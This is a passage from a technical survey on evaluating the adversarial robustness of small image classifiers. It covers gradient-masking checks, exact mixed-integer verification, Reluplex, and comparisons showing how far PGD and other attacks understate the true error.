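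Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gain over adversarial training came from real robustness or only from a distorted loss surface. Their plots for this MNIST network showed a loss peak at the original image, which can hinder an attack, yet the network also resisted thousands of attacks from random starting points. By the 3/N rule, 10,000 failures on an image are still consistent with a basin of attraction covering up to 3 parts in 10,000 of the ball. A proof could settle the question, but Mosbach and colleagues note that the available lower bounds were usually too small to be useful unless training had been designed to raise them, and such training may interfere with the defense under test.

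### The checklist for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking. The first section covered three, which concern gradient-free attacks, random sampling and attacks of unlimited size. The other two are a one-step attack that beats an attack with many steps, and a larger ε that doesn't make the attack more successful. They caution that the list may not describe every case. On the squeezed MNIST network, the list would have helped at first, because SPSA, a gradient-free attack, left 54.1% accuracy while the usual PGD attack left 70.6%. But a single run of PGD with 200 large steps left 39.0%, which made SPSA the weaker attack. That warning sign was then gone, although at least 34 of the remaining 39 percentage points of accuracy still didn't reflect real robustness.

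Researchers often run a simpler check, giving PGD more steps and restarts to see whether accuracy falls. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) did this in *MemLoss* for a method that reuses adversarial examples from earlier in training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy fell from 52.23% with 40 steps to 52.10% with 1,000, and from 52.23% with one start to 51.82% with 20. They concluded that the attack was "free from issues of gradient obfuscation".

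The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. A plateau between 40 and 1,000 steps shows that the runs have converged, but PGD with small steps also converges on the one-input network above, to a point that the network classifies correctly. Twenty restarts will probably find only large basins, and the ten-input network from the first section would almost certainly pass both tests with no change in accuracy.

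Other results from Mahdi and colleagues show that PGD was missing adversarial examples. On their main network, which they trained for longer, accuracy was 52.97% under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, and 49.79% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 3.18% of the test images, several times more than the check had found. The gap was similar, at 2.88 points, on a network they trained with TRADES, the established method on which theirs builds. Their method may therefore mask gradients no more than usual, and they did use AutoAttack for their headline results. But a stable PGD figure was not evidence that PGD had found all the adversarial examples.

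Shafahi and colleagues ran similar checks on a squeezed CIFAR-10 network. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, it had 52.30% accuracy, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group. An attack of unlimited size always succeeded, nine restarts lowered accuracy only to 49.86%, and plots of the loss around eight images looked smooth. With 1,000 steps, however, accuracy fell to 40.94%, a drop of about 11 points that the restarts and plots had barely suggested. Shafahi and colleagues called this a slight decrease and took the checks as evidence against masking, although they acknowledged that the network was now less robust than the adversarially trained one.

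Passing the full list of five is not conclusive either. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, added a second network that learns to correct the first one's labels. They tested the result on CIFAR-10, mostly at ε = 8/255:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| One step against many | 76.81% accuracy under one-step PGD, 44.83% under 40 steps |
| Attack without the network's own gradients | 70.13% under examples made on another network |
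| Very large ε | 0% |
| 100,000 random points, on images that survived PGD | no errors found |
| ε of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 | 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that their method does not use gradient masking. Yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 44.83% to 39.43%, and its lead over ordinary adversarial training shrank from 2.45 points to 0.42, less than the variation between runs. Their results in the L2 norm are more worrying. At the same stated radius, accuracy was 43.17% under Carlini and Wagner's attack but 10.63% under DDN, so Carlini and Wagner's attack missed adversarial examples for at least 32% of the images. Both attacks reduced the ordinary adversarially trained network's accuracy to less than 0.1%. The five checks had not revealed any problem, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues ran them with PGD in the L∞ norm.

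These checks all compare one search with another, or with the same search at a different setting. They expose masking when one search finds an adversarial example that the other missed. If an adversarial example exists but both searches miss it, their results agree, as they would on a robust network.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of masking that the usual checks don't detect. An attack on the margin aims to raise the best wrong score and lower the correct one at the same time. If these changes require moving the input in opposite directions and one slope is much steeper, the attack follows the steeper slope, even where the gentler one leads to an error. Attacking one score at a time before attacking the margin can avoid this. Ma and colleagues tested 17 defenses this way, and six lost more than two further points of accuracy compared with the best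 earlier single attack. They name label smoothing as a major cause. Like logit squeezing, it trains a network to be less confident.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates such screening by combining three warning signals, and reports detecting masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't show how many masked networks the screen missed. Counting those requires networks known to have adversarial examples. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues create such networks by planting an adversarial example in each, then check whether the attack finds it.

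## Exact robust accuracy of small image classifiers, and what PGD missed

The checks in the previous section all compared one search with another. On a small enough network, a computer can instead determine whether an adversarial example exists for each image, which shows how many an attack missed. Tjeng and colleagues tried this on 11 networks, and for five of them they got a definite answer for every image in the test set.

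### A ReLU with a switch

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers find its global minimum, not just a local one. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to be whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

Most of a classifier fits into a linear program as it stands. The weighted sums in each layer are linear equations, and the L∞ ball is two inequalities per pixel. Only the ReLU needs special treatment, because it bends. Suppose that a ReLU has input z and output y, and that z certainly lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues add one binary variable a and four inequalities:

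y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities give y = 0, the second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth has no effect because z is never below l. If a = 1, the second and fourth give y = z, the first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third has no effect because z is never above u. The inequalities therefore represent the ReLU exactly, with a = 0 when it is off and a = 1 when it is on.

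The solver then searches the ball for a point where a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. Any such point is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, the classifier is robust within the ball. The solver can also use the same constraints to find the distance to the decision boundary, by minimizing the size of the change to the input.

### The one-input network, solved exactly

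The network from the first section has margin m(x) = 1 + x − 7·ReLU(x − 0.2), and PGD from x = 0 missed its nearest error. To find the boundary distance, let x range from −2 to 2, so that the ReLU's input z = x − 0.2 ranges from l = −2.2 to u = 1.8. The program is to minimize d subject to

d ≥ x,  d ≥ −x,  1 + x − 7y ≤ 0

and the four ReLU inequalities. Each value of a leaves an ordinary linear program:

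| a | ReLU | Inputs covered | Margin | Where it errs | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off, y = 0 | x ≤ 0.2 | 1 + x | x ≤ −1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | on, y = x − 0.2 | x ≥ 0.2 | 2.4 − 6x | x ≥ 0.4 | 0.4 |

The smaller of the two answers, 0.4, is the boundary distance. PGD started at x = 0 in effect solves only the first row, because it never leaves the region where the ReLU is off.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and the general problem is NP-complete. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination. They first let each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a single linear program that covers everything the network can do and some things it can't. If this program contains no error, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver fixes one of the variables, first at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process on each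 half, dropping any half that contains no error.

For the one-input network with radius 0.35, z lies between −0.55 and 0.15. Letting a vary between 0 and 1 amounts to replacing the third and fourth inequalities with

y ≤ 0.15(z + 0.55)/0.70

The margin is then at least 0.475 − 0.5x, which is never below 0.3 in this ball. This proves robustness without branching, at a radius where plain interval arithmetic was inconclusive. The linear program gives a tighter bound because it uses the fact that both terms depend on the same input. Its bound is exact with a single input and a single ReLU, but usually not with many ReLUs.

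On the ten-input network at ε = 0.5, a solver needs only ten separate checks instead of a search through all 1,024 combinations of ReLU states. If any one ReLU is off, its copy of the margin is at least 0.5, so the network can't err. All ten ReLUs must therefore be on for an error to occur, and with them fixed on, the solver immediately finds the adversarial example that PGD almost never finds. This network is unusually easy because each ReLU depends on only one input.

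### Units that cannot switch

The bounds l and u also determine whether a ReLU needs a binary variable. If u is zero or less, the ReLU is off everywhere in the ball and y = 0. If l is zero or more, it is on everywhere and y = z. In both cases the unit needs no binary variable and doesn't add to the number of combinations. In the one-input network, the ReLU stays off in any ball of radius 0.2 or less, so the whole problem is linear.

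Most units in the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified were of this kind. The counts below are averages over the test images. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image.

| Network | ε | ReLUs | Not proved stable | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provability | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| The same design, trained against PGD | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
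| Large convolutional, trained for provability | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Residual network for CIFAR-10, trained for provability | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

Training for provability lowers a proved upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. The first two networks have the same number of ReLUs, but the second took almost 40 times as long to verify. The last one was quick despite its 1,906 undecided units, probably in part because it misclassified 73% of the unaltered images, and those need no verification.

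Tight bounds take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for units whose sign is still uncertain. They also drop any class that provably can't get the highest score. On the first network in the table, using linear programming from the start doubled the total time to 7.8 seconds per image. Computing the bounds for all possible images, rather than only those in the ball, raised it to 58 seconds. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric bound, as several earlier verifiers did, raised it to 77 minutes. With all these savings, the solver needed no branching for over 95% of the images, and the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier.

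### PGD's error rate and the true one

For every test image, on each of five MNIST networks, the solver found either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. The error rates include images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The last column gives PGD's failure rate on images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example.

| Network | ε | No attack | PGD | Exact | Missed by PGD |
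|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, for provability | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Two hidden layers, against PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Small convolutional, for provability | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Small convolutional, for provability | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Small convolutional, for provability | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

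At ε = 0.1, PGD was nearly right. It missed adversarial examples for 27 of the 10,000 test images on the first network and 71 on the second, and a difference that small would change few decisions. At ε = 0.4, it missed them for 976 images, so the network's robust accuracy was 51.0% rather than the 60.8% estimated with PGD. That radius is very large for MNIST, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image the same uniform gray.

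Even at ε = 0.1, where the overall gap was small, PGD failed on more than a tenth of the vulnerable images. The overall gap looks smaller because most images at that radius are either robust or easy to attack. The growth with ε may not be due to ε alone, because each row is a different network, trained for its own radius.

For the other six networks, the solver reached its 1,200-second time limit on some images, so their true error rates lie between the share of images with a known adversarial example and the share without a proof of robustness.

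| Network | ε | No attack | PGD | Adversarial example found | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, for provability | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, against PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, for provability | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, for provability | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% |
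| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, for provability | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, for provability | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

PGD underestimated the adversarial error in all six rows. On the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, it missed at least 4.4 points, about a third of the vulnerable images. The CIFAR-10 gaps were between 0.8 and 2.0 points, but these networks had little accuracy to lose. On the residual network, PGD missed at least 18% of the correctly classified images that were vulnerable.

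The timeouts matter most in the second and third rows. The small convolutional network trained against PGD has almost the same PGD error as the one trained for provability (4.10% and 4.11%). The provability-trained network's true error is 4.38%, but the PGD-trained network's could be anywhere from 4.21% to 7.21%, so these results don't show which is more robust. On the network with one hidden layer, the solver ran out of time on 16% of images. An incomplete verifier designed for that network had already certified 372 of them, which lowers the upper limit on its true error from 30.8% to 27.1%. Tjeng and colleagues also set the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. This narrowed the range to 15.0% to 18.3%, though for a slightly different network.

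A complete verifier with a time limit can be a worse attack than PGD. Tjeng and colleagues repeated the first experiment, where the exact error is 4.38%, using the free solver GLPK instead of the commercial one. The verifier then found errors for only 3.50% of images, fewer than PGD's 4.11%.

### How much a better attack recovers

Tjeng and colleagues don't state how many steps or restarts PGD had in these comparisons, so part of the gap may come from a weak setting. Lee and Chandrakasan later attacked some of the same networks using PGD with five random starts, and then with their corrections for tiny losses and for ReLUs that switch. On the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the results were:

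| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | 19.70% |
| PGD, five random starts | 21.04% |
| The same, corrected | 22.65% |
| True value | between 24.12% and 24.19% |

The corrected attack found about two thirds of what the first one had missed. On the CIFAR-10 residual network, it reached 77.14%, within half a point of the true value. A careful evaluator can therefore get much closer than the PGD columns above suggest. But without the exact figures, nobody could have known that this gap was so small, or that the gap on the other network was about 1.5 points.

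The exact figures also depend on computer arithmetic, because the solver and the software that runs the network round numbers differently. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to make the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues produce false proofs. They darkened a test image until the verdict was about to change from robust to not robust, and took the point in the ball with the lowest margin. Then they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding error made the real network misclassify the image.

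Few ordinary test images are likely to lie that close to the edge, so rounding probably has a tiny effect on the tables. It could only mean that the true error is slightly higher and that PGD missed slightly more, because anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it.

### Misses near the surface of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues examined which adversarial examples PGD missed on the four small convolutional MNIST networks trained for provability. They computed the boundary distance of every vulnerable test image, grouped the images by this distance into bins 0.01 wide, and recorded how often a single PGD run from a random start succeeded in each bin.

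PGD had a very high success rate when the nearest misclassified image was close to the original, but the rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. At the same distance, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained and attacked at a larger radius.

Tjeng and colleagues had expected the first result. If the nearest error is close, adversarial examples probably fill more of the ball, and more starting points lead to one. If the nearest error lies just inside the surface, there is little room for others. The ten-input network behaves the same way. Its boundary distance is always 0.4, but the chance that one random start succeeds depends on ε:

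| ε | Chance of success from one start |
|---|---|
| 0.41 | about 1 in 830,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 18,000 |
| 1.0 | certain |

At ε = 1.0, PGD succeeds from every start because moving left also leads to an error.

PGD tends to miss errors on images whose nearest error lies just inside the ball. This is a problem for evaluators because those images determine whether a network meets its stated radius. Tjeng and colleagues point out that somebody could exploit this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie close to distance ε, which would make it appear robust to PGD while it remained vulnerable. Ordinary adversarial training may accidentally have some of the same effect, since it corrects the errors that PGD finds, and PGD finds nearer errors more easily.

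The analysis is limited by its use of only one start per image. It can't distinguish an image on which half of all starts fail from one on which nearly all do, although restarts would help with the first and hardly with the second. The four networks also share a design and a training method, and only two of the study's 11 networks were trained against PGD.

### One network at several radii

Gowal and colleagues trained one MNIST network at ε = 0.4 using interval bounds, then tested it at three values of ε with 200 PGD steps and 10 restarts. They also ran the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues on the same images, with a limit of ten minutes per image.

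| ε | PGD error | Verified upper limit | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 0.58 points |
| 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 1.93 points |
| 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 4.54 points |

Images that neither the solver nor a looser backup method could settle in time count as errors in the third column, so the true gaps may be smaller. If there were few such images, the gap's growth with ε can't come only from comparing different networks. The gap also stays under 0.6 points at ε = 0.2, which is reassuring. On another network, trained at 0.2 and tested at 0.1, the gap was at most 0.12 points.

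One of the images behind such gaps is the handwritten eight from the first section, image 1,365 of the MNIST test set. PGD found no adversarial version of it, but the mixed-integer solver searched exhaustively and found one that the network labels "two". The network was trained with interval bounds at ε = 0.1.

Gowal and colleagues then plotted the loss on a flat slice of the ball that passes through the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's "two". The plot suggests two reasons why PGD failed. The adversarial examples occupy only a corner of the ball, and PGD can bounce between the ball's edges without landing in that corner unless its steps become small enough. Over much of the slice, the gradient also points toward PGD's answer instead of the "two", which is how PGD failed on the one-input network. Neither reason is certain, because a flat slice shows very little of a ball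 with 784 dimensions.

### Larger gaps after training against PGD

Tjeng and colleagues tested both of their PGD-trained networks at ε = 0.1, where gaps tend to be small. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) tested networks at values up to 0.3. Networks from plain adversarial training were too hard to verify. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust, even with an hour per image. They therefore also penalized large weights, set tiny weights to zero, removed rarely used ReLUs and penalized ReLUs that could switch between active and inactive within the ε-ball. For the resulting MNIST networks, the solver settled almost every image within two minutes.

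| ε | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | Solver's range | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.32% | 4.87% | 5.62% to 5.67% | at least 17% |
| 0.2 | 1.90% | 6.86% | 10.02% to 10.21% | at least 39% |
| 0.3 | 2.67% | 7.95% | 18.30% to 19.32% | at least 66% |

At ε = 0.3, PGD found adversarial examples for at most a third of the vulnerable images, and the true error rate was more than twice the PGD estimate. The two rates differed by over 10 percentage points, much more than the 3.1 and 4.4 points that Tjeng and colleagues found at the same radius on networks trained for provability.

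Training against PGD is a plausible cause, since it optimizes the weights to make PGD fail. The extra penalties might also contribute, but the penalty on switching ReLUs can't be the whole explanation, because a control network trained without it still had a gap of at least 7.8 points at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, PGD missed at least 2.1 points at 2/255 and 4.0 points at 8/255.

Misses on this scale can change which network looks best. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) studied networks whose weights and signals take only a few values, which makes exact verification faster. At a fixed test radius, training against stronger perturbations raised verified accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD, narrowing the gap between the two. Anyone choosing by PGD results would have preferred the less robust network.

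At ε = 0.3, the best public attack on the larger PGD-trained MNIST network that Mądry's group released left accuracy only 4.5 points lower than PGD with a single start did. In Xiao and colleagues' result on the small network, the solver's accuracy figure was more than twice as far below PGD's. The larger network may be more robust, or some of its adversarial examples may still be undiscovered.

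## Attack distances compared with the true minimum

Some attacks search for the closest adversarial example instead of one within a fixed ε. An exact verifier can compute the true minimum distance, which shows how much these attacks overestimate it. Two studies have made this comparison, and the attacks did better than the previous section's counts of images on which PGD missed an adversarial example might suggest.

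### Reluplex with binary search

*Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex, the complete verifier that the mixed-integer method later outpaced. Reluplex searches for an input that satisfies a set of linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues built it to check collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft and described it in *Reluplex* (2017).

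Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts with values that violate some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. It gives each ReLU two variables, its input z and its output y, and temporarily allows y to differ from max(0, z). It splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only if five repairs have not fixed the mismatch.

Take the one-input network from the first section, with margin 1 + x − 7y and z = x − 0.2, and look for an error within 0.5 of x = 0. One possible run goes like this:

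1. At x = 0 and y = 0, the margin is 1, which is too high for an error.
2. Raising y to 1/7 brings the margin to zero. But z is −0.2, so the ReLU's output ought to be 0.
3. Raising z to 1/7 repairs the ReLU and moves x to 0.343. The margin is now 0.343, so y has to rise again.

Each round cuts the distance from x to 0.4 by a factor of seven, but x never reaches 0.4. After five repairs, Reluplex splits the ReLU into active and inactive cases, and the active case gives x = 0.4 directly. PGD moves left from the same starting point, whereas Reluplex starts by requiring an error and works back to an input that produces one.

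Reluplex gives only a yes or a no for each radius, so finding the minimum distance takes several runs. On one input to an aircraft network, Katz and colleagues found an error within 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in about ten minutes that there was none within 0.025. The boundary distance therefore lay between the two. Carlini and colleagues turned this into a binary search:

1. Run an attack, and take the distance it finds as the upper limit and zero as the lower limit.
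2. Use Reluplex to check for an adversarial example within the midpoint of the two limits.
3. If there is one, lower the upper limit to the midpoint. If not, raise the lower limit to it.
4. Stop when the limits are no more than 0.001 apart.

On the one-input network, following the slope from x = 0 gives an upper limit of 1.0 on the minimum distance. Ten runs of Reluplex would locate the true minimum, 0.4, to within 0.001. Reluplex's proofs, like the mixed-integer solver's, hold only up to rounding error. Reluplex checks how much error has built up and corrects for it, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

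### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The upper limit in step 1 came from the attack that Carlini and Wagner had published the year before. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent to minimize

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ),  f = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ − Z_t, 0 )

D is the distance from the original image, Z is the logits, and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. Once class t has the highest score, f is zero and only the distance is left to minimize. If the constant c is too small, the search barely moves from the original image, and if it is too large, the search takes the quickest route to an error regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In their tests on MNIST, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best possible c 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

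Of the seven versions of f tested, the best found adversarial examples about a third as far from the original image as the worst did. Cross-entropy did poorly for much the same reason as on the ballot networks. Its slope was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search was far too large later.

The L∞ norm depends only on the pixel that changes most, so it needs a different distance term. Gradient descent on the norm itself would shrink the largest change while another grew, then shrink that one while the first grew back. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% each time all the changes fall below it. With steps of this size, even a perfect search could stop up to 11% above the true minimum. Still, Weng and colleagues found that this attack usually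 produced adversarial examples closer to the original image than PGD did.

### Ninety searches on a small network

Carlini and colleagues trained a digit classifier with three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, which reached 97% accuracy on MNIST. They picked ten test images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine wrong digits, for 90 searches in total. They then repeated the searches on a copy of the network trained against PGD. The table covers only the searches that finished.

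| Network | Norm | Finished | Attack's distance | True distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Trained against PGD | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Trained against PGD | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column gives the reduction as a share of the attack's distance. The attack's L∞ distances were on average about 13% longer than the true minimum. L1 searches were slower because the absolute value of each of the 784 pixel changes needs its own ReLU. Only six L1 searches finished, which is too few to support a conclusion.

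More than half of the L∞ searches on the ordinary network reached the time limit, which Carlini and colleagues don't state. The attack's distance averaged about 0.078 in these harder cases and 0.042 in the searches that finished. If the best distance found before the timeout is used for the unfinished searches, the average reduction over all 90 searches is 6.0%. This is a lower limit, because those searches might have found closer adversarial examples with more time. The figure for the network trained against PGD is more representative, because only nine of its searches timed out.

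### Large errors on a few images

In many searches, the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, so the attack had overstated it by roughly 43% to 67%. When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for many of the others too. On the network trained against PGD, for example, the true distances for one image of a nine were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's. The 90 searches therefore provide less information than searches on 90 separate images would.

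In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example for most of the target digits, as it does on the one-input network. Carlini and colleagues found that descent reached the nearest example much more often if they first took a small step toward it from the original image. A small step in a random direction made little difference.

The number of pixels probably explains this contrast. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so a random step makes almost no progress toward the solution. Random restarts can therefore miss the right basin of attraction even when it begins very close to the original image. An evaluator would need to know the solution already to take the step that works.

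### A proved gain from adversarial training

In L∞, 35 searches finished on both networks. In these, training against PGD raised the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose similarly, from 0.042 to 0.18, but an attack's distance can also rise because training has made the gradients less useful, which doesn't affect a verifier's distance. Carlini and colleagues believed this was the first proof that a defense not designed for provability had increased robustness.

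The comparison also showed no sign that the network had merely learned to resist gradient attacks. The true minimum distances were 12.3% smaller than those the attack found on the ordinary network and 11.2% smaller on this one, so the attack was about equally accurate on both.

The proof covers 35 pairs of an image and a target digit, all easy enough for the verifier to finish. Training increased the true distance by an average factor of 4.2, but in seven of the 35 pairs it shortened the distance, by an average of 12.8%.

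### UG100: 18 networks and seven attacks

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They wanted to know whether an attack could replace a proof when a system decides whether to trust a classifier's answer on a particular input. They computed the true distances with the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They published the results and all the adversarial examples as the UG100 dataset.

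The comparison covers 2,241 test images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, Marro and Lombardi trained three small network designs in three ways: with standard training, with adversarial training against PGD, and with adversarial training against PGD plus penalties that make verification easier. The 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and five of the six designs had a single hidden layer. None of the CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of unaltered images correctly. The training radii were 0.05 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, much smaller than the usual 0.3 and 8/255.

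Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on each image and kept the closest adversarial example found. Any wrong class counted, so this estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary, not to a chosen class. The solver had up to two hours per image in its main run. Marro and Lombardi left out the cases it couldn't settle, which were 12% of the total for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 44%.

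The table shows how much each attack overstated the true distance, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack | 18.5% | 509% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
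| Closest result from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats. Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary toward the original.

The pool of attacks came much closer to the true minimum distance than most of its members did alone, and the best single attack on one dataset was mediocre on the other. On MNIST, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Brendel and Bethge's attack were nearly enough, together overstating the minimum distance by 4.7%. FGSM and random noise added nothing to the full pool there.

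A pool also protects against a badly tuned attack. The table uses the "strong" settings, which Marro and Lombardi spent about three months choosing by hand. They also derived faster settings from these, with which the pool overstated the distance by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, this was slightly more accurate than with the strong settings and took much less computation. Brendel and Bethge's attack alone overstated the CIFAR-10 distance by 509% with the strong settings and 51% with the faster ones, probably because its step size was a hundred times smaller under the strong settings.

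The attack pool did worst on an MNIST network with eight convolutional filters, trained against PGD. It overstated the minimum distance for this network by 8.8% with the strong settings and 9.5% with the faster ones. It came within 1/255 of the true minimum on fewer than half of the images. A pixel value in an 8-bit image can't change by less than 1/255.

On all six designs, training against PGD made the pool's overestimates 1.3 to 2.7 times as large as on the ordinary networks. Carlini and colleagues found no such difference, but they tested only ten images and one design. The errors in UG100 are still small after training against PGD, but it is unknown whether they would stay small at the usual training radii. Xiao and colleagues' results at ε = 0.3 suggest that they might not.

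### From an average to a single image

Marro and Lombardi point out that an inaccurate attack can still be useful if its errors are predictable. If it overstated every distance by 10%, an evaluator could correct for that. They therefore fitted a straight line that predicts the true distance from the attack's distance, and computed R², the share of the variation in true distances that the line accounts for. R² averaged between 0.990 and 0.998, depending on the dataset and settings, and the lowest value for any network was 0.977.

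These R² values are very high, but they summarize all the images together. An R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical error equal to a tenth of the standard deviation of the true distances. Neither R² nor the average error sets a useful limit on the largest error. For example, if an attack is exactly right on 999 images and overstates the distance tenfold on one, its average overestimate is only 0.9%.

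Marro and Lombardi also tested a more cautious correction. They fitted a line that should lie below the true distance on 99% of images, then checked it on held-out images. The true distance fell below the line on 0.9% to 1.3% of these images in 35 of 36 combinations of network and settings, and on 4.1% in the remaining one. This is good evidence that a calibrated attack can give a reliable statistical estimate for new images from the same source. But calibration needs exact distances for the same network, which are currently available only for small networks. An attacker can also deliberately search for the roughly 1% of images where the true distance is below the line.

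An attack that makes only small errors in distance can still miss many images at a fixed ε, which is one way to reconcile these results with the previous section. Suppose an attack overstates every boundary distance by 5%. At ε = 0.1, it misses adversarial examples for images whose true distance lies between about 0.095 and 0.1. The measured robust accuracy is almost right if few images fall in that range, but the attack misses half of the vulnerable images if training has pushed their nearest errors out to just under 0.1. An evaluator who reports only the share of images that survive at one ε can't tell which case applies.

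### Other norms and larger networks

Both studies measured distance mainly in the L∞ norm, and any of their networks that were trained to resist attacks were trained against L∞ changes. The same attacks can do much worse in another norm. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested L2 attacks on networks for MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and introduced an attack that doesn't follow the gradient of a loss. A ReLU network is linear in any region where no ReLU switches, so a solver can find the nearest error within one region. The new attack starts from a training image of another class, moves it as far toward the original as it can while the image stays misclassified, and then solves this problem in several hundred regions around the best point found so far.

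The study compared each attack's accuracy figure with the lowest that any attack reached on the same network at the same radius:

| Largest excess over the best attack, in points | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 50.4 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, better of two settings | 61.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| New attack | 5.0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Gradient attacks did especially badly on networks trained against L∞ attacks, which fits what Tramèr and Boneh found about the thresholds in such networks. On CIFAR-10 the Carlini-Wagner attack was almost as good as the new one, so its failure on MNIST isn't a general weakness in L2. Because the error depends so much on the network, the data and the norm, it is hard to predict from two studies of small L∞ networks. The table could also understate the errors, since its baseline is the distance found by another attack, which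 may be larger than the true minimum.

Neither exact study included a network known to mask its gradients in L∞, such as one that had collapsed during FGSM training or one with squeezed logits. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their results might not hold for other defended models.

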